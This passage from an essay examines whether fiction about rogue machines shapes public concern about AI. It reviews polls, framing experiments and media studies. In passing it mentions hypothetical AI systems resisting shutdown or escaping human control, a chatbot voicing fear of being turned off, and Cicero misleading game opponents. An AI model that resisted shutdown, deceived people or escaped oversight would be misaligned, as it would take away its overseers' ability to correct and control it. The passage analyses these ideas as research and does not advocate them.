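The preference for human villains has a simpler possible explanation, though. Fraudsters already use AI to imitate voices and governments already use it in war, so people may just judge misuse more likely than rebellion, without drawing on the story of Plato's ring. The polls are good evidence that many people worry about AI without imagining a machine that rebels, but much weaker evidence that another story has taken the place of that one.

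### Whether catastrophic concern needs the rogue machine

A defender of the rogue-machine story can accept nearly everything so far. Lost commissions, faked photographs and untrustworthy executives are reasons for general concern, but nobody expects an image generator to cause human extinction. Perhaps people begin to think about extinction only when they imagine a machine with its own aims. If so, a new capability would have to fit the rogue-machine story to cause concern about catastrophe, though not to cause general concern.

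Some polling is consistent with this reply. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a survey that asked about the risks of AI's growth. It found that 65% of Americans saw a high risk that many jobs would disappear and 54% a high risk of greater economic inequality, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The familiar human troubles do seem to produce more concern about money and work than about survival. (The largest figure, 73%, was for AI hacking secure computer systems. It could belong to either side, because "AI hacking" might mean a criminal with a new tool or a machine acting alone.)

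Weapons designed with AI are a better test. If someone used AI to design a virus and released it, millions of people could die even though the AI obeyed its user throughout. If the public worries about this, then people can fear a catastrophe from AI without imagining a rogue machine.

People can imagine the end of humanity without a machine that has a will of its own. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of American adults, respondents could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, while 34% chose climate change and 26% a pandemic. AI could also kill a great many people through nuclear war or a pandemic while doing exactly what its user asked. Someone who already fears a pandemic can come to fear AI by adding one belief, that AI makes a pandemic easier to start.

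It is harder to say whether many people do add that step. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports a survey question about legal liability for harm from AI. Only 20% of adults chose the answer that Congress should protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm, such as helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon, while 59% said that people harmed by faulty AI recommendations should be able to hold developers or deployers liable. Demand Progress is an advocacy group, and wanting companies to be liable for a harm is different from worrying that it will happen. Only the first answer mentioned weapons, so we also can't tell how many people had them in mind. The Gallup result about foreign governments is similarly ambiguous, since an "attack" could be anything from false news stories to a war.

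In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 52% were more concerned about people misusing AI than about AI agents acting on their own. These figures add up to 125%, so at least 25% of adults must have given both answers.

This isn't quite proof. Some of those people may fear misuse mainly because of fraud or surveillance, and may still picture a rogue machine when a pollster mentions survival. The wording encourages that, because the question is about what "AI systems" might do, not what people might do with them. A better survey would ask separately how much people worry about mass deaths from an AI-designed weapon and from an AI that nobody controls. Half of the respondents would get the weapon question first, so that the question about an uncontrolled AI could not influence their answers to it.

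On present evidence, catastrophic concern probably does not require a story about a rogue machine, although the case for this is much weaker than the case that general concern does not require one. The best remaining argument that catastrophic concern does require such a story is about how the worry starts. Pollsters mentioned weapons or human survival to people who might not have thought of them otherwise, and a few films about killer computers may have done more to make the public associate AI with extinction than any number of reports about viruses.

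## The view that fiction does little to change opinion

On a third view, films add little to public concern about AI except a shorthand for it. Someone who fears that a powerful machine might get out of control can say "Skynet" instead of explaining the fear in a few sentences. On this view, people worry about AI for ordinary reasons, such as a job at risk or a company they distrust, and they would worry about as much if nobody had made *The Terminator*.

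The Minnesota truck driver who told the *Los Angeles Times* about the film fits this description, because he had already explained that self-driving trucks could take his job. So do the Budapest students who used film titles as shorthand. *Popular culture and genetics; friend, foe or something more complex?* describes similar habits in studies of how audiences think about genetics. People in those studies used films and magazines to talk about science, and generally knew which parts were fiction.

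If this view is right, mentioning Skynet should barely change people's opinion of a technology, while a new argument for or against the technology should change it. Researchers can test both predictions by choosing at random who sees the film reference or the argument, so that the groups differ only by chance in other ways, including how many films they have watched.

### Killer robots by another name

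Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Critics have accused the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a group of organisations that wants to ban these weapons, of using scare tactics. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, checked whether the campaign's name scares people and described the results on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics.

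The polling company YouGov put her questions to 1,000 Americans. Half read about weapons in dry military language, and half read about "lethal robots". A second question asked about banning "fully autonomous weapons" in one version and "killer robots" in the other. The wording made almost no difference, and the small gaps were within the survey's margin of error. Most people opposed the weapons under either name, and nearly 40% of the sample strongly opposed them.

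Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young also tested the influence of films in a 2018 study, which they summarised for Good Authority, a political science website. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of several popular films and series they had seen, including some about killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. The first half presumably had the killer-robot films in mind when they answered the questions about weapons, so they should have been more opposed if such films drive opposition. The reminder had no significant effect on the sample as a whole, and neither did the label "killer robots".

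Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their opinions. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons. Other researchers who study attitudes to these weapons list three common objections: the weapons might be especially prone to accidents, the law can't hold a machine responsible for hitting the wrong target, and letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity. All three apply even if the weapon has no aims of its own and either works as intended or breaks down.

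The political scientist Michael Horowitz found in his own study of American opinion that support for autonomous weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary. He discussed the study in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). So fixed opinions probably don't explain why the label failed.

These results are less decisive than they look. With 500 people in each half of a survey, chance can easily produce a gap of about six percentage points, so a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed. Carpenter's two accounts both describe 1,000 Americans and may draw on the same survey, which would make them one test. The comparison is also imperfect, because a machine that picks its own human targets resembles the Terminator whatever anyone calls it, and people who read the dry military wording may have thought of the film anyway.

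People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people were, and the difference was larger among those who answered the film questions first. Because the order of the questions was random, the larger difference is experimental evidence that thinking about films can change an opinion. But it comes from a small part of a modest sample, so it may be due to chance. Young and Carpenter conclude that only deep immersion in science fiction makes a difference, and that most Americans oppose the weapons because the weapons themselves are frightening.

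### Pictures and arguments

Autonomous weapons are an unusual case because they are designed to kill. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested how film images affect opinion of AI in general. Their experiment was part of a nationally representative survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020.

Everyone first read a short definition of AI. One group then read that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, which the researchers call the "social progress" frame. A second group read the "Pandora's box" frame, that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both, and a fourth read neither.

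Separately, the researchers assigned each person to one of four picture groups. The first group saw the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the murderous robot from a 2015 *Avengers* film. The second saw an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's assistant Siri, the third saw two friendly-looking household robots, and the fourth saw no pictures. With the four texts, this made sixteen combinations.

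Participants then said how far they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers reversed the answers about a ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 (strongly opposed to AI) to 4 (strongly in favour).

| Text | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both sentences | 2.55 |
| Neither sentence | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

The only clear difference was a small one, 0.18 points, between the hopeful sentence and the frightening one. Neither sentence produced a clear change compared with no sentence. The pictures had no significant effect on average. People who saw Skynet and Ultron were about as supportive of AI as people who saw a smart speaker.

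This is the best single result for the view that fiction does little, because the sample was large and nationally representative. But the pictures did affect support when combined with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains and read the Pandora's box sentence. It was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful sentence. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that the pictures alone were ambiguous, and that a sentence with a similar meaning helped people interpret them. If so, a picture of the Terminator may have no effect by itself but still make a real warning more effective.

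It is hard to judge how much difference the pictures made. The groups that scored about half a point apart differed in both text and pictures, so the pictures account for only part of the gap. The researchers describe the combined effect as small.

The average can also hide groups that react in opposite ways. Bingaman and colleagues checked whether the effects varied with gender, education, age, political party or attendance at religious services. The effect of the pictures differed between men and women, and the effect of particular combinations of text and pictures varied with gender and with age. They tested for fifteen such differences and found five, when chance alone would usually produce about one, so some of the five are probably real. But they don't report which groups the film villains put off, so we can't tell whether these results support the view or weaken it.

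Longer arguments had larger effects. In May 2024, researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 American adults to read either a brief definition of AI or the same definition followed by a mock news article of a little over 400 words. One article described benefits such as better diagnoses and lessons tailored to each pupil. The other described risks in the same areas, for example that students might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

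Participants then rated how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life, on a scale from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). The hopeful article raised the average rating by 0.40 points and the critical one lowered it by 0.80. The critical article also reduced support for developing AI and increased support for federal regulation. The gap between the two articles was a fifth of the scale's range, compared with less than a twentieth between the two sentences in the 2020 experiment.

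Most of the risks in the critical article were everyday ones that have never been the plot of a famous film. But the article also mentioned the harm that unfeeling robots might do, and because it combined many arguments, it is impossible to tell which of them had an effect. In a narrower experiment, people who received a negative message about AI's effect on the environment became more supportive of regulation and less supportive of subsidies for AI. That reaction is hard to attribute to fictional AIs such as HAL or Skynet.

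These experiments don't establish that arguments are more persuasive than films, though. Participants were given an entire article in the 2024 experiment but only a few pictures in the 2020 one. None of the experiments showed anyone a film, which lasts two hours and can make its audience care about the victims. ChatGPT also came out between the two studies. The researchers in 2024 removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, which left more attentive readers in those groups than in the comparison group and may have made the articles look more persuasive than they would be in ordinary life.

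### How often the news shows robots

Even if each picture of a robot has only a small effect, people might see so many that the effects add up. Critics often complain that editors illustrate every article about AI with a humanoid robot. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues checked this for six national German newspapers and magazines. They collected articles with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the headline or subtitle, from 2019 and from the twelve months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The 589 illustrated articles contained 818 images, and the researchers recorded what each image showed.

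People were by far the most common subject, making up 44% of the objects in the images from 2019 and 45% in the later ones. They were usually the scientists, managers or artists the article was about. Robots fell from 16% to 7%, while computers rose from 9% to 13%. In the later period, only 8% of articles about systems such as ChatGPT and image generators included a picture of a robot. The researchers suggest that journalists who had used ChatGPT began to think of AI as a computer program instead of a humanlike machine.

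The falling percentage is a little misleading, because the newspapers printed more than four times as many images of AI in the later period. The calculated number of robots rose from about 35 to 67, so German readers saw more of them. Nearly all of the later robots were humanoid.

The study also covers only respected national newspapers, and editors elsewhere may choose differently. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues describe two earlier studies that disagree. An automated analysis of news articles from 2015 to 2019 found that robots were the most common type of image and were becoming more common. A comparison of two newspapers found people in 72% of the images in the *New York Times* and 85% of those in *China Daily*, although when the AI itself appeared, it was typically a humanoid robot. So the complaint that the news shows mostly robots is probably wrong for some major newspapers but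 may be right for other outlets. None of these studies measured what readers thought after seeing the pictures.

### What people who watch science fiction think

If films make people worry about AI, people who watch more of them should worry more. Researchers have tested this many times, and their results conflict.

| Subject of the American survey | Attitudes of people who watch more science fiction |
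|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | More opposed, among the heaviest viewers |
| AI in general (2020) | No clear difference |
| Image generators (2022) | More supportive, and also more worried about artists |
| Copying a human mind to a computer (2024) | More supportive |
| Making other planets habitable (2024) | More supportive |

The row about image generators comes from *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024), the survey that included the experiment with four tweets. The last two rows come from a survey of 1,015 adults. Frequent viewers were keener on copying minds to computers, even though the television series *Black Mirror* had shown copied minds as prisoners and torture victims. A frightening story can apparently make a technology look exciting, or perhaps people who like the idea of such technologies enjoy stories about them.

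That second possibility, which also complicated the survey on image generators, means viewing habits can't settle the question either way. Some viewers may equally have been anxious about technology before they watched anything. Viewers also watch different things, and a survey that asks only how often someone watches science fiction doesn't distinguish stories about a dangerous AI, such as HAL, from stories about a benign one, such as Data from *Star Trek*.

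Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, asked about people's beliefs instead of their viewing habits. Their focus groups and survey of Americans, which had 1,222 responses, found that public knowledge of AI was patchy and that people's beliefs about AI in entertainment were related to their beliefs about real AI. We would expect this relationship if people learn about AI from films, but also if people who already fear AI, for whatever reason, find *The Terminator* more realistic than other people do.

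Following the same people over time helps a little. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) combines the March 2020 survey that contained the experiment with pictures with second interviews of 1,205 participants about six months later. Because the evidence comes from the same people, it doesn't independently confirm the experiment.

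In March, the survey asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned fiction. Only 35 of the 1,936 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet, and ten named HAL or *2001*. Another 554 gave answers about robots, which could come from films, factories or elsewhere. About 13% described a danger, most often that AI would take over or end the world, followed by surveillance and lost jobs.

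People who described a danger supported AI less than others did, by 0.26 points on the scale from 0 to 4. People who mentioned fiction did not clearly differ from others. We would expect this pattern if a film title is only shorthand. But one answer could count as both fiction and danger, for example if someone said that AI would kill everyone like Skynet. The analysis might then have attributed the film's effect to the danger.

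News coverage of AI during those months was more hopeful than frightening, yet people mentioned dangers more often than benefits. Films do not seem to explain this extra pessimism, because frequent viewers did not mention dangers more often than other people did. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention dangers, but they were also more likely to mention benefits.

Science fiction viewing also did not predict whether support for AI rose or fell over the six months, except in combination with other habits. Brewer and colleagues estimated that among people who followed technology news almost daily but rarely talked about technology, more frequent viewers became more supportive of AI, while among people with the opposite habits, more frequent viewers became less supportive. Perhaps news and conversation help people decide which lesson to take from a film, much as the sentences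 seemed to help people interpret the pictures. These combinations explained less than 1% of the differences in people's later attitudes, so they matter more to theories of the media than to the overall level of public concern.

News and entertainment habits may matter less for AI than for other subjects. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) reports on a panel of American adults surveyed between 2023 and 2025. Media exposure predicted their views of climate science, and of science in general, much better than their views of AI. They still judged AI scientists more harshly than the other scientists, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. Media exposure covers much more than films, however, so this is only indirect evidence about the influence of HAL and Skynet.

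### A lifetime of films

An obvious weakness of all this evidence is that most adults had known about killer robots for decades before any researcher showed them a picture of one. The Estonian defence institute ICDS (2018) quotes Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons and is struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate about these weapons. He wonders whether people would fear them at all if James Cameron had never made the films.

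An experiment with pictures can't test his claim, because showing Skynet to half of the participants measures only the effect of one more reminder on people who already know the story. That effect could be close to zero even if the films had transformed public opinion in the 1980s.

The design of the 2020 experiment makes this worse. Everyone, including the people who saw no film images, read a definition of AI as "computers being able to think for themselves", which also describes HAL.

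Following people for six months doesn't solve the problem either. To measure change, the researchers had to control for each person's initial attitude, which already included any influence from a childhood spent watching *The Terminator*. Comparing frequent viewers with people who rarely watch science fiction is a little better, but people who rarely watch it know the story too. Some of the Budapest students could describe *The Terminator* without having seen it.

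So the experiments don't refute Scharre's suggestion, but they make one version of it less plausible, in which the films left people with a fear they feel only when reminded of it. If that were so, a list of killer-robot films or a picture of Skynet should have brought out the fear in many people, and it mostly didn't. In the remaining version, the films gave everyone a permanent fear that needs no reminder. That could be true, but it can't explain why one new AI system alarms people and another doesn't, because people would have the same fear of both.

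A defender of the films can better answer the experiments by pointing out that nearly all of them changed only the *frame*, such as a label or a picture, and left the technology's *script fit* the same. To test whether fit causes alarm, researchers would have to describe two equally dangerous systems and give only one of them the features of the rogue machine. Any extra worry about that system would have to come from those features.

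Two experiments in Germany addressed part of this question by varying how human an AI seemed. In the first, 862 people read an article about AI, and machine-like wording made them trust AI more than humanlike wording did. In the second, 868 people talked to a chatbot. When it behaved in a more human way, they felt more as if they were with another person, and this feeling slightly improved their opinion of it. HAL also has a very humanlike manner, but the chatbot never threatened anyone or refused to be switched off, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a humanlike machine that did.

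## The view that resemblance to film makes a danger easier to dismiss

A danger's resemblance to HAL or Skynet could make people less worried about it, or worried about the wrong thing. Under the three views so far, it can only make them more worried or have no effect. Suppose a researcher warns that a future AI system might resist shutdown. Most listeners will recognise the plot. One laughs because it sounds like *The Terminator*. Another agrees that it could happen, but only in a few hundred years. A third thinks the danger is an AI that hates people, sees no sign of hatred in the chatbot on her phone, and stops worrying.

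We can call these reactions *ridicule*, *distance* and *misdirection*. Ridicule means people don't take a danger seriously because it sounds like a film. Distance means they accept the danger but place it in the far future. Misdirection means they watch for a hostile robot and overlook a system that causes harm without being hostile, or harm that AI is already doing.

If this view is right, an event that closely matches the rogue-machine story could sometimes cause less concern than one that doesn't. Its supporters disagree about much else. Some believe advanced AI could kill everyone and are tired of comparisons to the Terminator films, while others consider talk of extinction a distraction.

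### Sounding like a film

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complains in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He answers that he tries not to generalise from fictional evidence. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003 and defines the mistake as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for writing fiction.

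It is a mistake to treat films as a sample of possible futures, and the mistake is easy to miss because everyone who mentions *The Terminator* knows it is fiction. Writers invent plots, and studios choose among them, for reasons that have little to do with what is likely. Even a hundred films about rebellious machines are therefore no evidence of what machines will do, though they are good evidence of what audiences enjoy.

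A film is also no evidence that machines *won't* rebel. Someone who says "that's just *The Terminator*" and changes the subject is still judging a real danger by its resemblance to fiction. Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to leave the film out of the discussion, whichever side it seems to help.

People who campaign about AI have found it hard to avoid comparisons with film. Emilia Javorsky is a director at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from AI and nuclear weapons. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalls that early on, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She also says that people asked to imagine a powerful AI tend to think of a scheming machine, although real systems have no malevolence.

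*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers, describes how a joke about a film can turn into an argument, as critics attack the plot and believe they have answered the researchers. The plot of *The Matrix* is easy to attack because its machines farm people for electricity, and Eden points out that people produce very little and take a lot of resources to keep alive. Most of the researchers he had worked with explicitly rejected the idea of a robot uprising. Some critics still attributed film plots to writers who had taken care to disown them.

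Campaigners therefore have to decide whether to mention films. Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and observed the campaign's main events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), a study of how science fiction influences real politics. The campaign was willing to use films in public. Carpenter cites two 2014 articles by the campaigner Mary Wareham, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Wareham evidently thought the references would do more good than harm.

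The evidence that film references invite ridicule comes from the experience of people who give these warnings, not from measurement. In Carpenter's surveys, calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" made almost no difference to opposition, though it should have weakened it if film references made people laugh a danger off. That isn't conclusive, because the label may have amused some people and frightened others, leaving the average unchanged. A better test would give everyone the same warning about an AI that resists shutdown, mention *The Terminator* to only half of them, and ask them all how serious the danger sounded.

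### A problem for another century

Most of the Budapest students thought the darkest futures shown in films were 100 to 200 years away or would never happen. They can't have taken this timescale from the films' own dates, since Skynet starts its war in 1997 and HAL flies to Jupiter in 2001. Perhaps later warnings sound like another failed prediction because both years passed without a robot uprising.

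Experts also place the danger far in the future. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects arguments for not worrying about advanced AI, many of them about timing. One is that the horrors of science fiction are far off because nobody can see how to get there from current tools. Another compares the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that learning to make such systems safe may take even longer than building them, which would be a reason to start early even if the danger is distant. They are hardly neutral, since they sort the sceptics' arguments by type of mistake, and a sceptic may be right about the timing.

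Some of these judgements have dated quickly. In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics who study AI and its future for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). Almost all of them thought superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, belonged in fiction. One researcher called the idea that AI threatens humanity "absolute nonsense", because AI systems were inflexible and could do only narrowly defined tasks. That description was reasonable in 2020, but it doesn't fit the chatbots that millions of people now use for tasks as varied as answering tax questions and programming.

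Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He applies this to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and dismissed "fearmongering narratives". He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and suggests that a technology that could wipe out humanity should be at least that safe. To dismiss the danger from AI, the editors would have needed to be extremely confident that it was tiny, and Price doubts that they had the expertise for that.

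One objection is that this reasoning could forbid almost anything if someone invents a big enough disaster. Price answers that experts give an AI catastrophe a probability far from tiny. In one survey, machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 5% to outcomes such as human extinction.

None of this shows that films cause the sense of distance. Students who had never heard of Skynet might have considered the uprising just as distant, because they had never seen an AI kill anyone. *Nature*'s editors could also have put present problems ahead of future ones without thinking of a film.

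### Watching for the wrong machine

A more serious charge is that the films misdirect even people who take them seriously. Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, points out that science fiction is drama for a human audience, not a forecast, and that it often needs an AI that resembles a person or acts on its own, whatever real AI can do. Viewers may then learn to look for human signs of danger, such as anger, cunning or a wish for revenge.

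Most researchers who worry about advanced AI don't expect any of those signs. Eden writes that they fear indifference rather than malevolence. A chess program beats its opponent without disliking him. A powerful system with a badly chosen goal could likewise harm people because they were in the way, or because nobody had told it to take them into account, so someone waiting for it to turn evil would have no warning.

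Parra-Orlandoni (2026) makes a similar complaint about consciousness in an opinion piece published by the Harvard Kennedy School. She says decades of films have taught people, herself included, to watch for the day a machine "wakes up", and so to ask what AI is instead of what it does.

Not all films portray dangerous AI as evil. One academic whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed described HAL's killings in *2001* as an error of specification, because the system ranked the mission above the lives of the crew. That is very close to the danger that worried researchers have in mind. If viewers remember HAL as evil, popular culture may have misled them more than the film did.

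A related charge is that stories about rogue machines distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Chubb and colleagues asked academics about the common stories, and the academics named *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL. They thought such stories kept the public from understanding what AI can currently do, and that talk of superintelligence could distract from "the pressing issues of the day". One expected the future to be "more like Google than like The Terminator". Several added that these films often don't show the people who design and operate the machine, which makes it easier to blame the computer and harder to hold anyone responsible.

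They missed stories about ordinary uses of AI, such as care for the elderly, housework or climate research, and about what people want from it. The Future of Life Institute has tried to fill this gap with writing competitions. One winning television script was about a town where AI serves everyone equally, until a murder unsettles the residents.

However, the interviews show only how 25 specialists thought the stories affected the public, because Chubb and colleagues did not ask the public. Politicians have accepted the claim anyway. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, although it did not rule out a catastrophe.

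### Headlines about extinction

Researchers have tested this second version of misdirection more directly than any other part of the view. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. All the participants were American except for half of those in the second experiment, who were British.

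The study randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with a short opening text. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in writing quality.

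Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential and immediate harms, how likely each kind of harm was within ten years, and how great its impact would be. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with people who read none. "Unclear" means that the difference could easily be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi's correction for the large number of comparisons.

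| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | Up 0.28 | Up 0.25 |
| Whether AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 | Up 0.12 (unclear) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Down 0.42 (borderline) | Up 0.11 (unclear) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Up 0.36 (unclear) | Up 0.07 (unclear) |

If warnings of extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the figures in the last three rows should fall, but only one does. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact, as the critics predict. The June experiment was larger and did not reproduce this fall. Even after reading about extinction, participants in June rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them.

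The first row is also weak evidence against ridicule and distance, because people who read that AI might end humanity took the idea slightly more seriously. A similar question on a scale from 1 to 10 gave an unclear result. The headlines had no pictures of Terminators, so the experiments didn't test what happens when a warning looks like a film.

Hoes used the language of film when she announced the paper, writing that people prioritised current threats over "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes the announcement and objects to the phrase, but accepts the result. The phrase is a small example of the habit Yudkowsky and Eden complain about, though Hoes's own data showed that the warnings did no damage.

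The main limit of the experiments is that a rating scale lets people express concern about every risk at once. Newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time, so extinction could crowd out bias there even if no individual reader cared less about bias. Hoes was suitably careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments also did not test the other version of misdirection, in which people look for a hostile machine and miss an indifferent one.

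### Telling people that AI is not conscious

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) provides some evidence on that version. The institute, an American nonprofit, wanted to find ways of explaining AI that would lead people to think about bias and injustice. Its research involved more than 8,000 people between 2022 and 2024.

In a pilot survey, 250 people rated nine statements about AI, including that it can develop a consciousness. Each then read one of five short definitions of AI and rated the statements again. The two most effective definitions made people focus less on AI as a sentient being. One called AI a computer process for identifying patterns in large amounts of data. The other also described AI as finding patterns, but added that it has no awareness or consciousness like a human's. Overall, 21% of participants said their understanding had changed.

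The FrameWorks Institute gives no figure for how much the belief in sentience fell. Everyone in the pilot read a definition, so there was no comparison group, and people may have changed some answers just because they were thinking about the questions a second time.

In interviews and focus groups, some people began by arguing that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. When they read that AI is not conscious, they seemed reassured and started to talk about it as a technology that humans control.

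The institute counts this as a success because it regards the fear of a takeover as a misconception, but the reassurance is hard to justify. Whether people can keep control of an AI system depends on what it can do and what it is trying to achieve, so an unconscious system could escape control too. These participants seem to have believed, as the films suggest, that a machine must become conscious before it can become dangerous, so one sentence about consciousness was enough to calm them. This looks like misdirection, but the evidence is the institute's own account of a few conversations, and nobody checked whether the participants got the idea from films.

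The same research counts against the simpler idea that thinking of Skynet keeps people from noticing present harms. If it did, people should have noticed those harms once they stopped picturing Skynet, but a definition of AI alone did not teach them that AI can be biased. They needed a separate explanation of where bias comes from. The institute warns that hearing AI has no consciousness may make it seem objective and free of error. In a later survey experiment, two messages about the people who build and run AI systems lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% and 6%, though one result was borderline.

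The FrameWorks Institute's guide *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (August 2026) still recommends defining AI as a process that finds patterns in data to make predictions or support decisions. It also tells communicators to avoid metaphors in which AI "thinks", "decides" or "knows" on its own. The definition suits a program that scores loan applications better than an AI agent that carries out a long task with little supervision, and someone who relied on it might not see why anyone would worry about such an agent.

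### Getting a hearing

Films do at least get people to listen. Ware's warning about computer break-ins had attracted little official notice for sixteen years when *WarGames* brought the problem to Reagan's attention. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) recommends *The Terminator* to policymakers as a thought experiment, because nobody in the film's government realises what has happened until the missiles are in the air. Real governments have also been slow to notice new dangers or to act on them. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) accepts that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful AI, but argues that science fiction also makes such scenarios thinkable. Even Javorsky, who is tired of the Terminator, says that "you can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine".

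This is a good answer to the concern about ridicule, because a warning that some people laugh at may still do better than one nobody reads. It is a weaker answer to the concern about misdirection, because people can listen carefully and still come away watching for an angry robot instead of the actual danger.

Attention may also fade. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on extinction have not produced sustained public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't see how they fit into the story. They say concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. But extinction is a hard subject with or without a film, so the failure of these campaigns doesn't show that resemblance to *The Terminator* was to blame.

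A film's usefulness probably depends on what the audience hears next. Reagan could ask General Vessey whether the plot of *WarGames* was realistic, but most people who see a picture of a Terminator above a news article have no such expert to consult.

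## Do the capabilities that alarmed people share the features of the story?

The experiments on film images mostly changed a label or a picture and left the technology the same. Real AI systems differ in what they do, so past cases allow a test that those experiments couldn't. If a capability must fit the rogue-machine story to cause concern, the systems that alarmed people should score high on the six-point checklist, and none should score near zero.

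Many real systems show a feature only partly. A chatbot can write that it fears being turned off without doing anything to prevent it, and a program can mislead its opponent in a game without misleading its makers. Each system below therefore has two scores. The *strict* score counts only features that the system clearly showed. The *generous* score also counts doubtful ones, like the two examples above. Both scores cover the period when the public first heard of the system.

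| System | Technical advance | Fit, strict / generous | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson, IBM's quiz player (2011) | Large | 1 / 1 | Fascination and jokes |
| AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go player (2016) | Large | 0 / 1 | Shock in South Korea, front-page news elsewhere |
| Facebook's negotiating bots (2017) | Small | 1 / 2 | A few days of alarmed headlines |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Very large | 0 / 0 | Admiration, little alarm |
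| LaMDA, Google's chatbot (2022) | Moderate | 1 / 3 | A viral story and much scoffing |
| Image generators (2022) | Large | 0 / 1 | Anger among artists, wider worry about their jobs |
| Cicero, Meta's *Diplomacy* player (2022) | Large | 1 / 3 | Praise, little alarm |
| ChatGPT (2022) | Small over earlier models, but far easier to use | 1 / 1 | Huge interest, and more general concern by the next summer |
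| Microsoft's Bing chatbot, "Sydney" (2023) | Moderate | 2 / 4 | Widely reported unease |

The entries for technical advance are rough judgements. Most entries for public reaction are based on news coverage, because pollsters seldom asked about a particular system.

No system scores above two on the strict reading, so a capability evidently doesn't need to be much like HAL to cause alarm. The table also gives little support to a possible defence of the necessity claim, that one feature, speech, matters far more than the rest. Six of the nine systems used language, and four of those six caused some alarm (the exceptions were Watson and Cicero). Of the three that didn't, AlphaGo and the image generators caused some alarm and AlphaFold caused hardly any. The proportion is two-thirds in both groups, although with nine cases a single changed entry would alter the result.

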